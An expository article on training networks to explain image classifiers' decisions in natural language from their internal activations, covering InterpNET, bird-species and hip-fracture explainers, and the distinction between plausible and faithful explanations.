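# Explaining a classifier's decisions in natural language from its internal activations

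## Classifiers, activations and kinds of explanation

A classifier is a neural network that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. It might label a photograph of a bird with one of 200 species names, or an e-mail as "spam" or "not spam". The label comes with a probability but no reason, and the arithmetic behind it is far too long for a person to read. ResNet, a widely used image network, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image, using about fifty million learned numbers, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018).

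One response is to train a second network, an explainer, that takes numbers from inside the classifier and writes a sentence about why the classifier gave the label it did. *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) does this for bird photographs, on the stated assumption that "the network's computation and reasoning is represented in its internal layer activations". How much a reader can learn from the explainer's sentences depends on whether, and in what sense, that assumption is true. Testing it first requires defining what activations are and what kind of sentence counts as an explanation.

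### From photograph to label

A network computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Barratt illustrates this with a network that has one hidden layer, meaning one layer between the input and the output:

y = softmax(W₁ relu(W₂x + b₂) + b₁)

The formula is applied from the inside out. The input x is a list of numbers. In Barratt's bird system, these are 8,192 numbers that another, already trained network extracts from the photograph. The matrix W₂ turns x into a new list, where each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and b₂ adds a constant to each. The function relu then replaces every negative number with zero. Without relu, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix, and the hidden layer would add nothing. W₁ and b₁ combine the resulting numbers into one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities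 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three species become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's decision is the species with the highest probability.

The numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every photograph. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce while processing one input, so they change with each photograph. Barratt lists three groups: the input itself, f₁ = x; the hidden layer, f₂ = relu(W₂x + b₂); and the output probabilities, f₃. There are far fewer activations than weights. With 8,192 inputs, 200 species and a hidden layer of, say, 1,000 units, the network would have about 8.4 million weights and only 9,392 activations per photograph.

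Barratt's list includes the input, f₁. An explainer that receives f₁ could write a good sentence about the bird without using anything the classifier had computed.

Having the activations is also not enough to know the reason for the label. Gilpin and colleagues separate explanations of a network's processing ("Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?") from explanations of its representation, meaning the information it contains. They compare processing to a program's execution trace and representation to its data structures. Activations are intermediate results, so they belong to representation. Which entries of f₂ raised the winning species' score also depends on W₁, which an explainer that reads only activations never receives. At best, it can learn some of W₁'s regularities during training.

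### Three kinds of sentence about one photograph

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a Western Grebe, a waterbird with a long neck and red eyes, photographed on a lake to show that sentences about a classified image can serve quite different purposes.

A description states what is in the picture, such as "a large bird with a white neck and a black back" in the water. It may be accurate and still give no reason for the label "Western Grebe", because, as Hendricks and colleagues point out, the same words fit a Laysan Albatross. A justification gives evidence in the image that fits the label, preferably evidence that distinguishes the species from similar ones, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". An introspective explanation describes what in the network led to the label, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter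 2 has a high activation", where a filter is one of the small pattern detectors inside an image network. Hendricks and colleagues set out to produce justifications because these may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision.

The filter example uses technical terms, but an introspective explanation can also use everyday words. "Because there is water around it" is introspective, provided that the water is what raised the network's score. Some sentences can serve as either an introspective explanation or a justification. As a justification, "because it has red eyes" is correct if this bird has red eyes and Western Grebes generally do, which anyone with a field guide can check without examining the classifier. As an introspective explanation, it is correct only if the eyes contributed to this network's choice, which a field guide cannot show. A reader therefore cannot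 tell from the sentence alone which kind it is. Gilpin and colleagues note that some published methods openly offer justifications that do not represent the underlying decision process, as a way of building trust in the system.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two properties that are central to most arguments about explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme cases in which an explanation has one property but not the other. A copy of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could read it. Asking people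 which features they would use themselves, and presenting their answer as the network's reason, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the network.

Waterbirds is an image collection that researchers made to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land, so that 95% of the birds appear against a matching background: waterbirds, such as grebes, on an ocean or lake, and landbirds in a forest. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used standard training to teach a ResNet to label these images "waterbird" or "landbird". It labelled 93.6% of test images correctly, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they left out the 240 training images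 with a mismatched background, overall accuracy fell to 68.4%, and accuracy in the worst combination fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. In that combination, the classifier seems to have followed the background rather than the bird about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose this second network labels the grebe on its lake "waterbird". The explanation "because there is water behind it" is probably faithful, but a birdwatcher would reject it as a reason because a sparrow can also be in front of a lake. The explanation "because it has a long neck and a pointed bill" is plausible but probably unfaithful. Neither judgement about faithfulness is certain, because accuracy figures describe a network's behaviour over many images and a single decision needs its own test.

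Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a simple one. They remove a cue from the image, keep everything else as unchanged as they can, and measure how far the score for the predicted label falls:

Δ = score(photograph) − score(photograph without the cue)

If Δ is positive, the network was relying on the cue. The label may still stay the same, because the remaining evidence may be enough to produce it. The test depends on the quality of the editing, so Wang and Lu discard images in which removing the cue leaves conspicuous traces or alters the rest of the scene.

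Researchers call a cue like the water a shortcut or a spurious correlation. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the same birds as its running example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures contained a copyright tag. A faithful explanation of its decisions would have to mention the tag, even if that sounded absurd.

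An absurd explanation therefore does not prove that the explainer is bad. Lyu and colleagues point out that the network may not reason as people do, or the explanation may misreport its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they would not need one if they already understood the model. For similar reasons, nobody can supply training sentences that are known to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that systems that learn to write explanations from human examples learn mainly to sound plausible, with "no faithfulness guarantee". They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and imagine a judge who trusts a false account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend.

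Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. For example, someone who has read "because there is water behind it" should be able to predict that the model will classify a sparrow pasted onto a lake as a "waterbird". This test needs no access to the network's internals, but Lyu and colleagues note that an explanation can score well merely by revealing the label. Researchers who do have access can also run interventions, in which they change the activations and observe the output. Different tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter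 of degree, which seems right because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation.

### Writing a sentence from a vector, and scoring it

An explainer has to turn a vector, a list of numbers, into words, and it usually produces them one at a time. In the system of Hendricks and colleagues, the generating network receives the image's features and the last word it produced, keeps a memory of the earlier words, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws an end-of-sentence marker. Training uses target sentences that the explainer should learn to reproduce. At each position, the network receives the target's earlier words, and training adjusts the weights to make the target's next word more probable.

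Newer explainers use a whole language model as the generator. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the model a fixed prompt containing a placeholder and replace the numbers that normally represent the placeholder with the activation vector. The model then continues the text. In both designs, every word depends on the vector and on the words before it. A colour or body part is likely to follow "this bird has a yellow belly and a" whatever the vector contains, so fluent text is weak evidence that its content came from the activations.

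To score the sentences automatically, researchers compare them with reference sentences that people wrote about the same image. Three scores are common:

- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the generated sentence's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the references, averaged over several lengths.
- METEOR matches words and also accepts synonyms.
- CIDEr counts shared n-grams but gives more weight to rare ones, so that "red eyes" earns more than "has a".

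All of them measure overlap with a reference sentence. If the reference is "this bird has a red eye and a yellow beak" and the explainer writes "this bird has a red beak", the explanation is wrong about the beak, but all six of its words and four of its five word pairs occur in the reference. The scores also don't depend on the classifier, so the same sentence would get the same score if the classifier were replaced with one that responded only to water.

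### Why language models enter the subject

Much of the recent work on explainers concerns language models, which do not look like classifiers at first. A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Each of these steps is a classification in which the vocabulary supplies the labels. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) puts it this way, with the example of a model that has to continue "a man is walking his" and gives some probability to "dog". The output formula is nearly the same as the bird classifier's. In the notation of *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), the probability of token y after text x is

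p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the vector of activations in the last layer, g(y) is a vector of weights for token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The vectors g(y) play the same role as the rows of W₁ in Barratt's formula. Training is similar too. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes the usual penalty, cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and notes that it is standard for classification.

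Language models differ from image classifiers in scale and kind. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that vocabularies usually run to tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of activations in a layer, and that some tokens are much more common than others. There is also often no single correct label, since "the man is walking his" could continue with "dog" or "daughter to school". But both kinds of model have the same sort of activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction to the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes as long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. If an explainer invents details about a language model's activations, or leaves out information they contain, that is a reason to check explainers of image classifiers for the same faults.

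The thing being explained carries over less easily to language models. A bird classifier makes one decision per photograph, and the explanation is about that decision. A language model makes a decision at every token, and explanations of its activations usually describe its state at some point in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and read the activations at the line break. The explainer's text was about a verse ending in "rabbit". But the model's next word was "His", and "rabbit" came only at the end of the line, six words later. Even if the explanation is correct, it describes what the model was preparing to write later and does not explain why the next word was "His".

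The two cases overlap when someone asks a language model for a one-word label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The next token is then the label, so asking why the model gave that label is the same question as for the grebe. A description of the model's state may not answer it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can correctly identify the state but omit or misstate its effect on the output.

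## Training a network to explain a classifier from its activations

Hendricks and colleagues presented their 2016 bird system as the first deep network to justify a visual classification in sentences. They built it by modifying a captioning network, which describes what a photograph shows. A year later, InterpNET used many of the same parts but also fed the activations of the classifier's hidden layers to the sentence generator.

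### A sentence writer that receives the features and the label

The 2016 generator takes 8,192 numbers from a bird classifier's last layer before the species scores, along with the species the classifier predicted. Hendricks and colleagues expected the species to help with ambiguous images. If the generator can't tell whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow, knowing the species makes one more likely.

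A "relevance loss" trains the generator to reproduce sentences that people wrote about each photograph. On its own, this loss does nothing to discourage sentences such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", which can be accurate but fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that identify the species. During training, the generator writes a sentence of its own, and a separate sentence classifier guesses the species from that sentence without seeing the photograph. The reward is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species, C. The whole system minimises

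L = L_R − λ · E[p(C | sentence)]

Here L_R is the relevance loss, λ sets how much the reward counts, and E is the average over sentences the generator might write. Ordinary training cannot optimise the reward directly, because the generator draws its words at random and the words drawn do not change smoothly with its weights. Hendricks and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward.

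Two captions for a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, a black bird with striking red eyes, show the intended effect. A plain captioning network wrote "this bird is nearly all black with a short pointy bill", while the full system wrote "this is a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak".

Hendricks and colleagues also trained versions of the system with parts removed. The captioning network, which received only the image features, scored 27.7 on METEOR. A "definition" version, which received only the label and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, scored 27.9. The version with both inputs but no reward scored 28.1, the version with the reward but no label scored 28.8, and the full system scored 29.2.

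The sentence classifier recognised the species from 59% of the full system's sentences and 22% of the captioning network's. Hendricks and colleagues consider this measure unfair because they had trained some versions to do well on it. Their tests with people showed smaller differences. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of all five versions for 91 images. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, followed by the definition version at 2.92. In the published version of the paper, crowd workers read a sentence and chose which of two photographs it matched. They chose correctly for 56% of the images when given an explanation and 52% when given a description.

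The label can also introduce errors. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a Cliff Swallow and the label "Painted Bunting", a much more colourful species, the generated sentence mentioned colours the swallow did not have. For a follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Hu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check sentences from the 2016 model against 2,000 test images. About three-quarters of the phrases were correct, but only about half of the sentences were entirely correct. The follow-up added a critic, a network that scores how well each phrase matches a region of the photograph. Using the critic to choose among 100 candidate sentences raised the share of entirely correct sentences to about 60%.

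The 2016 generator receives the classifier's last features and the predicted species, but not the intermediate-layer activations that produced those features. These inputs were enough to justify a prediction, which was the stated aim. Hendricks and colleagues expected later models to look "deeper" into networks and perhaps begin to explain their internal mechanisms.

### How InterpNET reads the hidden layers

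Barratt proposed reading the hidden layers because a classifier turns its input into more and more abstract features until it reaches a label. On this view, the intermediate features are steps in the network's reasoning. Barratt also drew an analogy with human vision, noting that the visual cortex is active even when people only imagine an object.

Each training example is a triple (x, y, E) of an observation x, its correct label y and a sentence E that explains the label. In InterpNET, the classifier learns from x and y, and the explainer learns from E and the activations that the classifier produces for x. By contrast, a captioning network learns only from pairs of an image and a sentence.

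To give the explainer those activations, Barratt joins them end to end into one long vector:

r(x) = [f₁, f₂, f₃]

As before, f₁ is the input, f₂ the hidden layer and f₃ the class probabilities. If the classifier has two or three hidden layers, r(x) includes all of them. The explainer has to learn which of these numbers help predict the words of the sentences.

The input f₁ is a heavily processed version of the photograph, taken from the second-to-last layer of a network that other researchers had trained to recognise the same 200 bird species. That network uses bilinear pooling, which multiplies visual features in pairs and adds up the products over the whole image. This produces about 250,000 numbers per photograph. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015) describes a way to compress them to 8,192 with little loss of accuracy. After further training on the birds, the full and compressed versions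 both had an error rate of 16.0%.

Barratt's classifier is a small network on top of a large one, and r(x) contains no activations from the large network's earlier layers. Hendricks and colleagues' generator received features from the same layer of the same type of network, along with the predicted label. InterpNET's f₁ and f₃ provide much the same information, although f₃ also includes the probabilities of the 199 species that the classifier did not choose, and the main addition is f₂. Barratt also leaves out the reward for species-specific sentences, which makes the system simpler to train.

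### From the vector to a sentence

The explainer is a two-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has a memory and generates text one word at a time. The lower layer receives the previous word. The upper layer receives the lower layer's output and r(x), which stays the same at every step.

Barratt took this arrangement from research on image captioning, as Hendricks and colleagues had done. *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014) compared three variants on matching images with captions. A two-layer LSTM that kept words and image separate in the lower layer did about as well as a one-layer LSTM. A two-layer LSTM without that separation did worse than both on every measure, so the extra layer did not help by itself.

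InterpNET has two losses, both of them cross-entropies:

L_C = −log p(y | x)

L_E = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, r(x))

L_C is the classifier's loss for one photograph. The explainer's loss, L_E, is the sum of the penalties for each word in a human-written sentence. If the next word is "belly", the penalty is 0.69 when the explainer gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave it 0.01. L_E does not measure whether the classifier relied on the belly.

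### Keeping the classifier unchanged

Barratt trains the classifier until it stops improving, then trains the explainer. Both stages use Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, and early stopping, which ends training before a network fits its training examples too closely. Barratt also tried alternatives, but training in this order was simplest and worked best.

Training adjusts a network using the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. The activations in r(x) depend on the classifier's weights, so the explainer's loss depends on those weights too. If training also updated the classifier's weights using this gradient, it would change the classifier to make the sentences easier to predict. A hidden unit that helped to separate two similar gulls might instead start to signal that the word "grey" is likely, and the classifier could get worse at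 telling gulls apart.

Barratt prevents this by stopping the gradient at r(x). Training to lower L_E then treats r(x) as constant and adjusts only the explainer. The stated purpose is to avoid reducing the classifier's accuracy. Stopping the gradient also means that the explainer describes a classifier that learned from species labels alone. If the classifier had also learned from the sentences, its activations might contain information about beaks and bellies only because that information helped lower L_E.

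Later designs keep even more of the system fixed. *DeViL* (2023) leaves both the vision model and a ready-made language model unchanged, and trains only a small translation network between them. This network turns the activations at one position in one layer into a prompt for the language model, which writes the description. DeViL can therefore describe individual parts of an image at several depths of the vision model, whereas InterpNET writes one sentence from all the layers together.

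### The birds and their sentences

Barratt tested InterpNET on the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) collection, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has ten sentences describing it.

The sentences come from Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*. They wanted text that would help a computer match images with descriptions, including images of species absent from its training data. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them three example sentences and a diagram of a bird's parts. Each sentence had to be at least ten words long and describe only the bird's appearance, without naming the species or mentioning the background or what the bird was doing.

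Barratt treats these sentences as explanations because they tend to mention features that distinguish one species from another, such as "a white belly, brown back and a white eyebrow". But Hendricks and colleagues, who used the same source, stress that nobody collected the sentences as explanations, and point out that not everyone who described a Bronzed Cowbird mentioned its red eyes. The instructions also excluded descriptions of the bird's surroundings. If a classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, an explainer trained on these sentences would have seen almost no examples of how to say so.

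### The scores

Barratt trained several versions of the explainer with different inputs. The "output only" version gets just the class probabilities, f₃. Three others get all the activations of a classifier with one, two or three hidden layers. A captioning version gets only the 8,192 input features. The table gives results for these versions and the 2016 system on the standard CUB test images. Higher is better in every column.

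| What the explainer received | METEOR | BLEU | CIDEr | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 55.6 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
| All activations, one hidden layer | 36.1 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
| All activations, two hidden layers | 37.9 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 79.0% |
| All activations, three hidden layers | 31.7 | 47.3 | 54.3 | 76.7% |
| Input features only (captioning) | 32.2 | 48.2 | 55.5 | 81.3% |
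| Hendricks and colleagues, 2016 system | 29.2 | not given | 56.7 | not given |

The classifier in Barratt's output-only version, InterpNET₀, has one hidden layer despite the subscript, according to the commands in *Code to reproduce InterpNET*. The classifier in the next row has the same depth, so the 1.1-point difference in METEOR between the two rows comes mostly from giving the explainer the hidden layer and the input as well as the probabilities.

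The version with two hidden layers has the best text scores, although its classifier is less accurate than the one with a single hidden layer. With three hidden layers, the text scores fall below those of the captioning version. According to Barratt, too few layers give the explainer too little information, and too many cause overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Changing the number of layers changes both the classifier and the vector that the explainer receives, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately.

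Barratt was surprised by how well the output-only version did. It scored 35.0 on METEOR from 200 probabilities, well above the 32.2 of the captioning version, which had all 8,192 image features. Barratt suggests that the output-only version memorised the best sentence for each species, which would also explain why its CIDEr score was 14 points below the best version's. The definition version of Hendricks and colleagues was designed to do this, and it also slightly outscored their captioning network.

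Barratt writes that every version beat the 2016 system on both METEOR and CIDEr, but the captioning and three-layer versions have lower CIDEr scores than that system. The METEOR scores of the two papers may not be comparable either. Both papers include a captioning network of the same general design that receives only the 8,192 features, and it scored 27.7 in 2016 but 32.2 in Barratt's experiments, so something other than hidden activations must account for that gap. The number of reference sentences may explain part of it. Barratt's code compares each generated sentence with ten references, while Hendricks and colleagues mention only five per image. METEOR keeps the best match, so additional references can only raise the score.

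Barratt also checked some of the sentences against their photographs, marking each descriptor as valid or invalid. The captioning version produced more descriptors but was often wrong, which Barratt attributes to its lack of information about the species. The versions that used the classifier's activations seemed the most accurate.

Barratt concludes from the scores that InterpNET's design is better than captioning for explaining a network's classifications. Barratt also takes the scores as "substantial evidence" that the activations represent the reasoning behind the classification, because every version that read the classifier's activations or output, except the one with three hidden layers, scored higher than the version that read only the input features.

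### Doing without human-written explanations

InterpNET needs a written sentence for every training image, and what it learns to mention depends on what the annotators chose to mention. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) argue that such explainers often reproduce the annotators' biases instead of the model's reasoning. Their alternative, TEXTER, uses no human-written explanations and tries to identify what mattered to the decision before putting it into words.

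TEXTER first estimates how much each unit in a layer contributed to the winning label's score. It selects the six units with the largest contributions and generates an image that activates them strongly. It then uses a simple learned mapping to convert the classifier's features for this image into the space of CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as comparable vectors. TEXTER compares the result with about 130 candidate phrases and returns the closest ones.

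Yamauchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". An earlier method, which translated the features of the whole image, returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". But the words still come from outside the classifier. A language model and an image-reading model receive the predicted label and propose the candidate phrases, so TEXTER can't report a reason that neither proposed.

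### Sentences for a hip-fracture detector

Barratt suggested trying InterpNET outside image collections like CUB, for example on skin cancer or fraud. The following year, *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2018) applied much the same design to X-rays, although it cites neither InterpNET nor the 2016 bird system. Its classifier, a type of image network called a DenseNet, detected hip fractures about as well as a human radiologist. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.994, meaning that 99.4% of the time it gave a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen one without.

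Gale and colleagues had 50,363 pelvic X-rays, 4,010 of which showed a hip fracture. They also had the original radiology reports, but the wording and content varied too much to make good target sentences. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, therefore relabelled the fractures with a few standard terms for how far the bone was displaced, whether it was comminuted (broken into several pieces), and whether one part had been pushed into another. Oakden-Rayner writes in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability* that this took around three hours, compared with six months for the original dataset. A template with a total vocabulary of 26 words turned the labels into sentences such as "There is a mildly displaced comminuted fracture of the left neck of the femur".

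This restriction reflects what text generators could do in 2018. Oakden-Rayner described the output of systems that tried to write complete radiology reports as "mostly gibberish". By July 2026, the model described in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* could draft complete reports from images, earlier scans and clinical history. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained its image-reading part on about six million pairs of images and reports. The model is for research only and is not cleared for clinical use.

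The hip-fracture explainer reads only the classifier's final activation map, which divides the X-ray into an eight-by-eight grid of regions and has 412 numbers for each. The classifier averages the regions before making its decision, but the explainer receives them separately. The explainer is a two-layer LSTM with an attention mechanism. Before generating each word, it gives every region a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the region's numbers by that weight. A word about displacement can therefore draw mainly on the part of the image where the bone is broken. As in InterpNET, the classifier's weights stay fixed while the explainer learns.

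The explainer averaged a BLEU score of 78 on the 348 fractures in the test set. The same network scored 26 when Gale and colleagues trained it on the original report sentences. They found the higher score unsurprising, since short sentences with a fixed structure are easy to reproduce. They left out X-rays without fractures because these all had the same target sentence, which would have inflated the score.

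The radiologist who had made the labels then checked the generated sentences for 200 fractures. They described the character of the fracture appropriately in 98% of cases and its location in 90%, compared with 78% for character and 99% for location in the original reports. Most of the explainer's location errors were off by one position along the bone, while the reports' shortcomings were usually that they didn't describe the character of the fracture at all. The comparison somewhat favours the explainer, because it had learned to use the terms this radiologist considered important and the doctors who wrote the reports had not.

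The 98% is the most interesting figure because the classifier never received labels for displacement or comminution. Its training labels did include fracture location, so the explainer's success with location is less remarkable. Gale and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to represent the character of a fracture while learning to detect fractures. The result supports the view that this information is available in the final activation map, but it does not show that the detector relied on it. Oakden-Rayner also concedes that a language generator was unnecessary because a few extra output units could have predicted the terms and a program could have put them into the template.

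Gale, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues asked five doctors to imagine that a diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and to rate explanations of it for 30 fractures on a scale from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's output, averaged 4.4. The generated sentences averaged 7.0, and the two together 8.8. Gale and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2018 version that "doctors" prefer the sentences, but in *Producing radiologist quality reports for interpretable deep learning* (2019) they limited the claim to the doctors they tested.

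These ratings measure how satisfying the explanations are, which is what Gale and colleagues set out to improve. They acknowledge that doctors often explain a decision after making it, and that the explanation may not accurately reflect how they reached it, but argue that other doctors expect and accept such explanations. All 30 cases were real fractures, so the ratings don't show how the doctors would have responded to a fluent sentence supporting a wrong diagnosis.

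## What it means for activations to carry a classifier's reasoning

Gale and colleagues could read the character of a fracture from their detector's activations, but they could not tell whether the detector had relied on that information. Barratt's assumption that a network's activations represent its "computation and reasoning" does not distinguish between information the activations contain and information the network uses. The assumption combines several claims, one of which is nearly a mathematical certainty, while the others need evidence.

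### Barratt's argument

Barratt starts from the view that each layer represents what matters for the label more abstractly than the one before, and infers that the activations contain whatever is relevant to the classification. Barratt then treats the activations, joined into r(x), as the reasoning itself.

The inference that the activations contain the relevant information is largely sound. Treating them as the reasoning itself is a much stronger claim, because a list of everything that might have mattered doesn't show how the network weighed it. Barratt words both claims cautiously, calling the inference "reasonable to assume" and writing that the reasoning "can be viewed as" the activations.

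### What a complete layer must contain

In a simple feedforward network, each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer's activations. If two photographs produce exactly the same activations in one layer, they also do so in every later layer, and they get the same label with the same probability. Therefore, if the network gives two photographs different labels, their activations must differ in every layer. Whatever caused the different labels, whether a beak, a lake or a copyright tag, affected the activations in every layer.

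Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give a statistical version of this argument. They treat the layers as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before, and derive

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; hⱼ) ≥ I(Y; hᵢ) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Y is the correct label, X the input, hⱼ an earlier hidden layer, hᵢ a later one, and Ŷ the label that the network predicts. If one layer loses information about the correct label, no later layer can recover it, so a network that classifies well must have kept the necessary information in every layer.

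This holds only for a complete layer. In a ResNet, for example, some connections carry numbers around a group of layers, so the activations inside the group are incomplete.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because the photograph itself meets it. The pixels contain everything that could affect the decision, but we wouldn't call them the network's reasoning. A layer also has to preserve only the differences that change the output. Suppose a network's hidden layer has a single unit that adds 1 for a waterbird's beak and 1 for a water background, and the network answers "waterbird" when the total is at least 1. A bird with a waterbird's beak in a forest and a bird without one on a lake both give a total of 1. The network labels both "waterbird" for different reasons, but the hidden layer holds the same number for both, so we can't tell from that number whether the beak or the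 background produced the label.

### Five claims in one assumption

Suppose a classifier labels the grebe on the lake "waterbird", and an explainer reads its activations and writes "because there is water behind it". Five things have to be true for activations to support explanations like this.

The activations have to store the information that there is water. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small and often linear decoder trained to predict a property from activations. If the probe works on new photographs, the property is decodable. With the adding unit above, no probe could determine from a total of 1 whether there was water. An explainer given only that total has to leave out the water or guess.

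The classifier also has to use the information, meaning that changing it in the activations would change the decision. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers research on whether networks represent features in a form that a linear decoder can read, treats storage and use as separate claims. Storage concerns the path from the input to the activations, and use concerns the path from the activations to the output. A probe tests only the first path, so it cannot establish use. When a classifier stores information without using it, an explanation can mention something that is in both the photograph and the activations but had no effect on the label.

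In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that activations represent a property only if they store information about it and the classifier uses that information. Following Harding, they also require that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. In the bird example, a researcher would copy the water information from a lake photograph's activations into a forest photograph's, and the classifier should become more likely to treat the forest bird as if it were on a lake.

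The activations that the explainer reads must also be enough to determine the classifier's reason without the classifier's weights or the layers that the explainer doesn't read. Otherwise, two classifiers with different reasons can produce the same activations, and the explainer will give the same account of both.

The classifier's reason has to be expressible in words. A classifier might rely on a weighted mixture of several hundred texture patterns that has no name. An explainer would then have to choose the nearest familiar word, such as "water" for a smooth grey-blue texture that also occurs in fog. That explanation would seem right for a grebe on water but would mislead anyone who used it to predict how the classifier handles a sparrow in fog.

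Finally, the explainer has to get the information from the vector instead of guessing it. If it has learned that grebes are usually on lakes, it can write "because there is water behind it" even when the vector contains no information about water. The guess may be correct, but if it is false, it is a confabulation, a specific false claim that came from the explainer rather than the vector.

### Two classifiers with identical activations

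A small example shows how the numbers can be insufficient even when the activations store everything relevant. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each photograph. The number x₁ is 1 if the beak has a colour typical of waterbirds and 0 if it does not, and x₂ is 1 if the background is water and 0 if it is land. The hidden layer simply copies them, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Classifiers A and B are the same up to this point and differ only in the last step:

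logit of A = 2·h₁ − 1

logit of B = 2·h₂ − 1

A logit is a score that the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns into a probability, here the probability of "waterbird". The formula is the same as softmax over two labels with the other label's score fixed at 0.

For the grebe on the lake, the input is (1, 1) and the hidden layer is h = (1, 1). Both classifiers compute 2·1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. In Barratt's notation, r(x) consists of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.73 for both. Yet A's decision depended on the beak and B's on the water, as the other possible inputs show.

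| Beak (x₁) | Water (x₂) | A: logit | A: probability of "waterbird" | B: logit | B: probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |

If someone replaces the lake with a forest, the input becomes (1, 0). A's probability stays at 0.73 and B's falls to 0.27, so A still predicts "waterbird" and B now predicts "landbird".

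An explainer that receives only the vector for the original photograph cannot distinguish A from B. The explanation "because of the beak" is right only about A, and "because of the water" is right only about B. Mentioning both cues is wrong about both classifiers, since each ignores one of them. A larger explainer would do no better, because the vector does not contain the difference between the classifiers.

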